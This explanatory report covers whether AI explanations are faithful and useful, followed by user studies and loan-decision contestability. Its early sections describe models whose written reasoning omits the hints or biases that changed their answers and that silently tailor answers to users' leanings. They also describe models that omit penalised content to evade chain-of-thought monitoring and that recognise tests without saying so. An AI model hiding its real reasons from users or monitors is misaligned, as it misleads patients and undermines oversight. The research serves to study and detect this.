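When a patient asks a language model to explain advice it has already given, the explanation is the weakest evidence of how the model produced that advice, because it only has to be consistent with what is already in the conversation.

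Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer because the model takes it as input. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains several ways the text can also mislead. The model may in effect have settled on an answer at the start and then written a rationalisation. Writing the text may let the model do further computation that the words don't describe. The exact choice of words could even carry information that no human reader would notice.

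Some chatbots cite sources, which are closer to a justification of the advice than to an explanation of why the model gave it. For example, a link to a hospital's guidance on chest pain can show the patient that the advice is sound, but not that the guidance led the model to give it.

Finally, researchers can try to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns input text into output. This does not rely on the model's own account, but someone has to translate the numbers into words, and the translation can be wrong.

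### Planted hints

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by changing a detail that should not matter, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention that detail. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

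Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added biases to the questions, for example by arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

Those models predate special training in extended reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two models that had this training, in a study called *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, according to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning,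 so a chain of thought that looks thorough isn't evidence that it is faithful.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. The rates were lowest when the hint was an earlier answer attributed to the model (35.5%) or an answer the user had suggested (53.9%), which are both common in ordinary conversations.

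These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of them.

### Hints in emails and documents

Newer chatbots also draw on a user's emails, notes and past conversations. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes their reasoning less open. They put questions on which people disagree to 15 downloadable models, including large ones from 2026 such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One question was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained a clue to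 the user's leaning, worded identically whether it appeared in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had fetched.

The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's leaning without any sign in the reasoning that the model had decided to tailor it:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the leaning × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

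For example, if half of the answers follow the leaning and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers are tailored with no record of the decision in the reasoning. Every model gave such unrecorded tailored answers more often when the clue came from a fetched document, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Telling a model to name its sources and state how each one shaped the answer did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between clues in messages and clues in documents in seven models, and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently tailored their answers to clues in the user's message more often. Gema and colleagues did not test medical advice, but a patient whose emails show that she dislikes medication has reason to wonder whether a chatbot that can read them is recommending exercise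 on its merits.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) raises a reasonable objection to all hint tests. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint does not by itself prove reasoning unfaithful. A short account of a decision omits many real influences, and an omission is less serious than a false reason. They recommend adding other tests, such as corrupting part of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after a tester deletes or falsifies a supposedly decisive step, that step was probably not decisive. Davies and Bearman also suggest rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then performs worse, the exact wording affected it in a way a reader could not see.

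### A treatment recommendation that fails the test

Matton and colleagues also tested medical reasoning with questions from a medical licensing exam. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low. At the hospital she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses intravenous fluids and, later, meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, inpatient psychiatric care, antidepressants and appetite stimulants.

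The researchers removed one fact at a time and collected 50 responses to each version. They measured the effect of each removal as

effect = sum over treatments y of P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

where P(y) is the share of responses that recommend treatment y in the original case and P′(y) is the share after the removal. The effect is zero if nothing changes. If one treatment's share fell from 90% to 60% and another's rose from 10% to 40%, it would be about 0.31. A fall from 90% to 77% would give about 0.07.

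The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, include these:

| Fact | Effect of removing it | Explanations that gave it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental state affected the recommendation more than any other fact in the case, but the model never listed it among its reasons. It always listed her blood pressure and pulse, although removing them made little difference to the recommendation. The recommendation may still have been medically sound, since a doctor would also consider a patient's mental state when choosing a treatment. But someone who used the explanation to check the recommendation would recheck her blood pressure, and nothing would prompt them to check the note about her mental state, even if it was wrong.

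Matton and colleagues summarise faithfulness as the correlation between the effects and the stated reasons, on a scale from −1 to 1. For this case it was −0.27, but the uncertainty range runs from −0.75 to 0.22, so the pattern in the table is more informative than the figure. Across 30 medical questions, the three models they tested scored between 0.30 and 0.50. All three models are now old, so the result illustrates the method better than it describes current chatbots.

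### Do the explanations predict anything?

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because when a model ignores a hint, there is no influence to disclose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a chatbot says it rates a patient as likely to have heart disease because of his age, a reader should be able to guess that its answer might change for a younger man with the same symptoms.

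In their experiment, a model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second AI model then predicted the first one's answer to a real case that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

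If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors and the score is 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. All had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. On average, a model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small, and much of an explanation's value seems to come from being a sensible account that any capable model could have written.

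About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human readers make better predictions, although the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the cases. A chatbot's reasons therefore carry some information on average, but that does little to help a patient who cannot tell whether the reasons she was given are misleading. Mayne and colleagues warn that being informative on average may not be enough where safety is critical.

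### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also train models to explain themselves better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) first used existing research tools to identify, for example, which words in a prompt had influenced an output. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, written as plain descriptions. The models learned to describe cases outside the training data, and a model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. However, the descriptions can be only as reliable as the tools that produced the findings.

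*Position* (2026) suggests using faithfulness tests as a training goal. If the model's reasoning presents a fact as decisive, the developer changes that fact, runs the model again and rewards it when the answer changes as the reasoning implied. This seems promising because the reward depends on what the model does rather than on how convincing its explanation sounds. Rewarding text that merely looks right is riskier. Davies and Bearman note that when developers penalise certain content in a chain of thought, a model may learn to leave that content out without changing its behaviour.

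### Putting internal states into words

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a way to turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into readable text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

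A description that allows good reconstruction can still be partly false. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model that researchers examine. It also mentions stronger evidence from some examples in which researchers edited a description and the model's output changed accordingly. That is hard to explain if the description had nothing to do with the model's workings.

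A more direct approach, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. One could ask such an oracle whether the patient's gender influenced the advice. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the answers are hard to evaluate because the oracle may reconstruct the conversation's text from the activations and answer from that, much as an outsider would after reading the transcript.

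These tools matter because a model's written reasoning leaves things out. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested, and that these signs do not always appear in its reasoning. Researchers hope such tools could one day reveal an influence on the advice a patient receives that no amount of questioning would bring out. So far, they use them mainly to look for dangerous behaviour, and nobody has shown that the tools can give patients reliable reasons for individual recommendations.

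### What users can get today

Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons, and many chatbots can cite web pages, but a model's full written reasoning is harder to get. People who run a downloadable model can read all of its reasoning. The leading commercial services generally show a summary at most, and summarizing is another step where information can be lost. Davies and Bearman say companies keep the full text private because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers, which would help the public only indirectly.

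The full reasoning text may also be getting less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that the reasoning was less helpful to people checking it for problems. The model can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind said the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so users cannot compare chatbots on faithfulness before choosing one.

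Tools that read activations need access to a model's internal numbers, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* mentions that the developers have released code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, but using them takes technical skill.

### What a patient can check herself

The patient decides for herself whether to see a doctor, so she often doesn't need to know what produced the advice. She most needs a justification for it, which she can look for outside the chatbot. If the chatbot cites a hospital's guidance, she can open the page and check whether the guidance supports the advice, applies to someone of her age and condition, and is up to date.

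A patient should read the source itself, because a chatbot can misreport it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how faithfully models report a document's contents. For documents the paper calls opposing sources, 65.1% of a Claude model's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from the source. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source with no sign of this in its reasoning. Correcting bad information may well protect a patient, but she should know that she is reading a correction and not a summary.

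She can also try the researchers' tests herself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit a text so that their own answer would change, then checks whether it does. The patient could ask, "What would have to be different for you to tell me to wait?" If the answer is "no family history of heart disease", she can describe her symptoms again without the family history and see whether the model tells her to wait. She should do this in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off and without mentioning what she hopes to hear, because Young's results show that earlier answers and users' suggestions can sway a model without this appearing in its reasoning.

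If the advice stays the same, the family history may still have influenced it, because her symptoms alone could have been enough to prompt it. A change in the advice may also be due to chance. A chatbot that recommends one option 74% of the time, as GPT-3.5 did with the nurses, will give different answers about 38% of the time when asked the same question twice. She would need to ask each version several times before concluding much from a change. If the advice is to get help urgently, she should follow it instead of testing it.

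Rephrasing the question is a quicker check. She can put the options in a different order, or ask "Is it safe to wait?" in one conversation and "Is it dangerous to wait?" in another. If the chatbot answers yes to both, she should rely on neither answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used such contradictory answers to find unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns against treating consistency as a sign of faithfulness. It compares such a model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will pass many exams but miss the patient whose heart tracing pointed to something else.

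Asking a language model how confident it is can help, but the answer isn't worth much by itself. Mayne and colleagues found in early experiments that explanations were more informative when the model expressed higher confidence. They also note that models are inconsistent at estimating how likely they are to be right, so "90% sure" may not mean right nine times out of ten. It is more useful to ask what information would settle the matter. If the answer is a blood test or an examination, the patient can take that suggestion to a doctor, whatever the real reasons for the chatbot's advice.

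These checks would not be enough for Ana if her bank used a language model to assess her application, because she cannot rerun the bank's system. If the bank copied the model's stated reason into its letter, the letter might describe a procedure the bank had never applied, and so fall short of what EU law requires. The bank would first have to test that reason on her file more than once, since a language model's answers vary by chance.

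## Testing whether people understand the explanation and are helped by it

Even if Ana's bank has checked that its reason for refusing her is true, she may misread the letter, or understand it and not know what to do next. Researchers have tested explanations on many thousands of people. In most of these experiments, the participants received advice from an AI system and then made the decision themselves, as a loan officer or a patient does. Far fewer studies involve people like Ana, who receive a decision someone else has made.

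### Two early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like Ana's formula, multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's estimate. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments.

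People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's estimates, although following it would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The most surprising result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so its estimate was too high, and people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also did better in an experiment where everyone first made their own estimate. This is a reason to list an applicant's facts before any points, as the letter to Ana does, so that the applicant checks the facts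 before reaching the arithmetic.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found explanations helpful when the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI would therefore have improved their performance. To avoid this problem, the researchers chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school entrance test.

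On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words that led to the answer did not help, as participants who saw the highlights were right 88% of the time. Across the tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

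Accepting wrong advice in this way is called over-reliance, and an average can hide it. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 1 point when the AI is right but lowers it by 5 points when it is wrong. On average, accuracy rises by only 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points. But a patient who got wrong advice would have been better off without the explanation.

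The exception was the book reviews, where one type of explanation made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

### Newer evidence on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only a little better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average benefit may be an overestimate. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in how much they helped. A bank therefore cannot assume that a letter will help its recipient just because it contains a counterfactual.

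Individual studies still differ on whether explanations help people. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation, which improved performance. By contrast, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. It suggests that an AI that explains its reasoning can lead even experienced people to worse decisions than one that only makes a recommendation.

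The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was. Relevant, high-quality explanations were among the things that helped. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

### Feeling informed

People tend to trust an AI system more when its recommendations are explained. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Whether this greater trust is good depends on whether the system deserves it.

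*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) distinguishes between feeling that one understands a system and actually understanding it. Participants who had explanations felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, which partly accounted for their greater over-reliance on it. Those who scored higher on an objective measure of how well they understood the features also made better decisions. An institution that only asks its customers whether a letter was clear is measuring only whether they feel they understood it.

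Asking people which explanation they like has a similar weakness. In the beer experiment, 70% of participants who saw explanations written by experts found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that people favour explanations that fit what they already believe. Some considered features such as gender, age and marriage useless or irrelevant in an explanation. A bank that chose the most popular version of its letter might therefore leave out the factor an applicant would want to dispute.

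Giving people more to read does not reliably help them. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations, particularly several kinds at once, sometimes increased mental effort or slowed people down. Changing the format may not help either. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a small study of medical diagnosis, the format affected how much effort people felt they had made and how much they trusted the AI, but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

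### Court rulings and the intention to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The results, all on seven-point scales, appear in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

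Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute the increase in trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

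Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had similarly found, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, that people thought AI judges were less fair than human ones, but that the gap narrowed when litigants got a hearing and when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret.

A court should treat people with respect whether or not doing so affects appeals. Fewer appeals can also be good for litigants, since someone who accepts a sound ruling against her saves months and legal fees. But the Dublin figures do not separate sound rulings from mistaken ones. Reading a general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as reading how it had reached the recommendation (0.93). A general account is the same for every litigant, so it cannot help anyone tell whether her own ruling is mistaken. Such an account, which would fit Metikoš and van Domselaar's phrase "procedural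 sedatives", is likely to discourage people with good grounds for appeal along with everyone else.

People may also behave differently when facing a real ruling than when imagining one, and there is little evidence about people facing real rulings. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the research, found no study of how people in the UK justice system were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases. The evaluations it found examined the people who operate the systems.

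### When fewer challenges are a good sign

The same question arises for a bank that sends out a new letter and gets fewer complaints. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and compares its old letter with three new ones:

| | Challenges from 200 wrongly refused people | Challenges from 800 rightly refused people | All challenges | Justified challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old letter | 60 (30%) | 240 (30%) | 300 | 20% |
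| Letter A | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 200 | 60% |
| Letter B | 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 200 | 20% |
| Letter C | 30 (15%) | 10 (1%) | 40 | 75% |

Letters A and B both cut the number of challenges by a third, but counting challenges would not show that they do so for different reasons. Letter A helps people judge their own case, so twice as many people who were wrongly refused challenge the decision, while letter B discourages everyone from challenging.

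Looking at how many challenges succeed is not enough either. Letter C does best on that measure, but 170 of the 200 wrongly refused people never complain. A fall in challenges is a good sign only if wrongly refused people challenge at the same rate as before or a higher one.

To measure that rate, the bank has to find mistakes that nobody complained about. It can take a random sample of refusals from a few months ago, so that people have had time to respond, and have staff review each one in full. For this purpose, a refusal counts as wrong if it rested on a false fact or a misapplied rule. If 5% of refusals are wrong, reviewing 2,000 will turn up about 100, which is enough to estimate the challenge rate to within about 10 percentage points. The bank must then correct the mistakes it found. To compare two letters fairly, it should assign them at random.

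### Loan officers who avoided explanations

Explanations are also supposed to protect applicants by helping bank staff notice when a model discriminates, but that works only if the staff read them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) recruited people to act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of 10,000 dollars at stake. An AI had rated one of two unemployed borrowers low risk and the other high risk. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the rating. Chan planned for 2,500 participants in this main experiment, according to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

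*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others earned a dollar if the borrower repaid. Those with a stake in repayment were more likely to look at the ratings and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

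The participants apparently preferred not to learn that the profitable choice might be discriminatory. They do not seem to have been avoiding extra reading, because the gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised the estimated risk, people were 7.4 points more likely to divide the loans equally. So the explanation could change decisions, but the people with the most reason to ignore discrimination were the least willing to read it.

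The participants were not professional loan officers, and a one-dollar bonus is a poor approximation of the incentives in a lending career. Even so, a bank should not rely on staff to open explanations voluntarily when their pay depends on repayment. It could display the explanation next to every score, or have auditors whose pay does not depend on repayment read a sample. Sending the explanation to the applicant also helps, because she has no financial reason to avoid reading it.

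A second experiment found a different reason people neglect explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

After this news, the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable. Before the news, learning that the gap was the reason would have changed little, because people usually assume that a gap follows a dismissal. Afterwards, participants could disregard the label if they learned that the gap was the reason, and take it seriously if they learned that it was not. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

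Ana could make the same mistake. If one of her two "missed" payments was really the bank's error, an explanation would help her a lot by showing that the error led to the refusal, but she may not realise this until she has read it. Chan's participants were judging someone else's loan, so the comparison is not exact, but the study suggests that a small number of requests is poor evidence that applicants don't need explanations. Several legal rights to an explanation, including the one in Article 86 of the AI Act, depend on the person asking. A bank can avoid this problem by sending an explanation with every refusal.

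### A test for the letter

Before it uses a letter, the bank can try it on people who resemble its applicants. Each volunteer plays an imaginary applicant and gets a folder with her payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement. The volunteer then reads the letter and does four tasks, with the letter still in hand. For a letter like Ana's, they might be:

1. **Say which data the bank used.** The volunteer picks from a list that contains the three real features and some false ones, such as age and occupation.
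2. **Predict the result for a changed case.** Would Ana have got the loan with one missed payment and an income of 25,000 euros? Would she have got it with no missed payments and the same income?
3. **Spot a planted error.** In half of the letters, one of the missed payments is a payment that the bank statement shows as made on time.
4. **Choose a next step.** The options include asking for a review, correcting a record, applying again later and accepting the decision.

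The changed cases should not appear in the letter, or volunteers can copy the answer. According to Ana's letter, one missed payment instead of two would have been enough. A volunteer who remembers only that will say yes to the first question in task 2, but the score would be −1 + 1.25 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.15, so the bank would still refuse her. With no missed payments, the score would be 0.45 and she would get the loan. A volunteer who answers both questions correctly has understood that the effects of the features are added together.

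About one in 18 people who guess on ten yes-or-no questions will get eight or more right, so the bank should give a second group a polite letter of the same length that contains nothing about the case, for example that the program "carefully considers a range of relevant factors". If that group predicts 60% of the changed cases correctly and readers of the real letter predict 84%, the real letter has cut mistakes from 40% to 16%, a reduction of 60%. Mayne and colleagues scored language models' explanations in the same way.

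If the empty letter raises trust and lowers the wish to complain as much as the real one does, the information in the real letter is not what reassures people. The bank can also ask all volunteers how well they think they understood the decision. A letter that leaves people confident but wrong is worse than one that leaves them confused, because a confused applicant may ring up and ask.

In the third task, some volunteers will report errors in letters that have none. The bank should subtract the share who do this from the share who find the real error. If 70% flag the flawed letter and 20% flag the correct one, the score is 50 percentage points, while a group that flags every letter scores zero.

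The right answer to the fourth task depends on the case. A volunteer whose folder contradicts the letter should ask for a correction rather than look for a better-paid job. If the letter is accurate, applying again after a year without missed payments may be sensible. A debt adviser who does not work for the bank could decide the right answers before the test.

People may also want to object to a rule that the bank applied correctly. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people deciding whether to contest a decision need to know what a system is for and how the institution uses it, as well as how it processes data. The bank could therefore add a fifth task, asking people to explain why it counts time at an address and what objections someone might raise.

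Volunteers with an imaginary folder know less than real applicants do about the life it describes, which makes errors harder to spot. But they have more time and less to worry about, so the test may overstate how well Ana would cope on the evening the letter arrives. The bank should therefore also measure real challenges, as described above.

### Readers whom an average hides

As with faithfulness, a good average can hide poor results for one group. If one reader in ten has a different first language, and 40% of them pass the test compared with 90% of everyone else, the overall pass rate is still 85%. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) points out that the people AI systems in justice are most likely to serve poorly are also the least visible in evaluations. It adds that no study specific to UK justice has measured how the effects differ between groups.

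Explanations may even widen the gap between people who know a lot about AI and people who know little. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found a stronger link between explainability and understanding among those who knew more about AI. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show cause and effect, but a bank should take this possibility seriously.

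It should therefore recruit enough people with low literacy, with various disabilities and with other first languages to report each group's results separately. Forty people per group would give an estimate accurate to about 15 percentage points, enough to reveal a gap as large as the one above. These volunteers should use the letter as they would at home, with a screen reader, a translation app or a relative's help. They should be able to answer aloud, because a written test would partly measure how well they write.

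Some failures are easy to fix once noticed. A screen reader may skip the minus sign in a score of -0.5, and a blind applicant then hears that she scored 0.5 when the bank requires 0. Writing "half a point too low" avoids this and helps sighted readers who are not used to negative numbers. Someone who speaks the language well enough to work in it may still not know a word such as "overdraft". For people who cannot use any written version, the bank can explain the decision by phone or in person, and it should test that conversation with the same four tasks.

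## Giving people what they need to challenge a recommendation

Once Ana understands why the bank refused her, she can accept the decision and ask what to change before she applies again, which researchers call recourse. Or she can argue that the bank made a mistake and should reverse it. Contestability is her ability to show that the decision may be wrong and get it reviewed.

Information that helps with recourse may be useless in a dispute. Advice about recourse has to concern things Ana can change, such as her income, while a complaint may concern things she can't, such as her sex or her birthplace. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse assumes cooperation, because the applicant accepts the bank's decision as sound. In a dispute, the bank may prefer that she never finds the error. If the decision was wrong, advice about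 recourse can even harm the applicant, who might spend two years working towards a higher salary because the bank mistook another customer's missed payment for hers.

### What makes a refusal wrong

To say what evidence could overturn a decision, one first has to say what a correct decision is. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two kinds of correctness and compare them with what the bank actually does:

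- normatively correct: grant the loan if the applicant would repay it
- epistemically correct: grant the loan if P(repays, given x) > τ
- actual decision: grant the loan if the model's estimate from x̃ > τ

Here x stands for the applicant's true features and x̃ for the features in the bank's records. The threshold τ is the lowest chance of repayment the bank will accept.

Suppose the bank sets its threshold τ at 90%, and 85 of every 100 people with Ana's features would repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct because 85% is below the threshold. If Ana is one of the 85, the refusal is normatively incorrect. The bank accepted some errors of this kind when it chose its threshold, but not errors caused by false records or by a model that misestimates the repayment rate.

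These definitions hold the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this an advantage, because most disputes are negotiated out of court, and a bank will find it hard to reject an argument that follows from its own rules. The definitions don't help someone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair, for example because the threshold is too strict or past discrimination shaped the data.

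### Why common explanations show only an error nearby

Many researchers expect people to contest decisions by combining an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. Their model, a large decision tree, refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 1,382. LIME, a method that approximates a model's behavior around one case, also gave the loan amount a small positive weight. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, so the model must be wrong somewhere.

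But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344, since a sound model might refuse both. The applicant has found an error near her case, but the decision in her case may still be correct. LIME on its own proves even less. For example, if a model's estimate for some applicants falls from 97% to 95% as their income rises, the estimates are odd, but with a threshold of 90% they all still get a loan.

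The tree was also a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Better models should produce fewer such absurdities, so applicants would have less to cite when they challenge a decision.

The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule under which cases like the applicant's nearly always get the same result. In the German data, a smaller tree refused all 83 past applicants who had a certain current-account status and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. If people with enough savings should get loans of that length, the model was wrong about the ten of the 83 who had those savings. It could still be right about an applicant without them. An applicant with enough savings can argue from the savings alone and doesn't need the anchor.

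Common sense can be mistaken too. A lender may rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse an almost identical 17-year-old, who cannot legally take on the loan. Ana's formula also never conflicts with common sense, because more income helps and missed payments hurt. None of these methods would therefore give her anything to object to, even if her refusal was based on a mistake.

This argument concerns what it takes to reverse a decision, but a complaint can lead to a review with much less. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the result. An applicant who would have got the loan by asking for 38 more has surely met the standard for a review.

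### Wrong data

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, and false records are the simplest. The bank's letter to Ana mentioned a missed payment on her overdraft on 2 June 2025. She has never had an overdraft. The account belongs to another customer with the same name. With one missed payment instead of two, her score is

−1 + 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = +0.1

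and the bank should grant the loan.

A feature attribution would not have revealed the error. It would have listed missed payments first, accurately reflecting how the formula used a false record. A counterfactual might have revealed the error, depending on which factor it mentioned. "You would have got the loan with one missed payment" would puzzle a woman who knows she has missed only one, but a counterfactual about her income would not have alerted her to the error. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant. They propose that the bank show people their records and ask them to confirm that these are right. The bank could do this before it decides.

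The proof that wrong data can be enough assumes that the applicant can establish her true features and that the model gives the right answer when it has the right data. A bank can hardly dispute the second condition without casting doubt on its own model. The first can be hard to meet. Ana cannot easily prove that an account she has never seen is not hers, while the bank has the date of birth and signature of whoever opened it, so it makes more sense to ask the bank to show that the account is Ana's.

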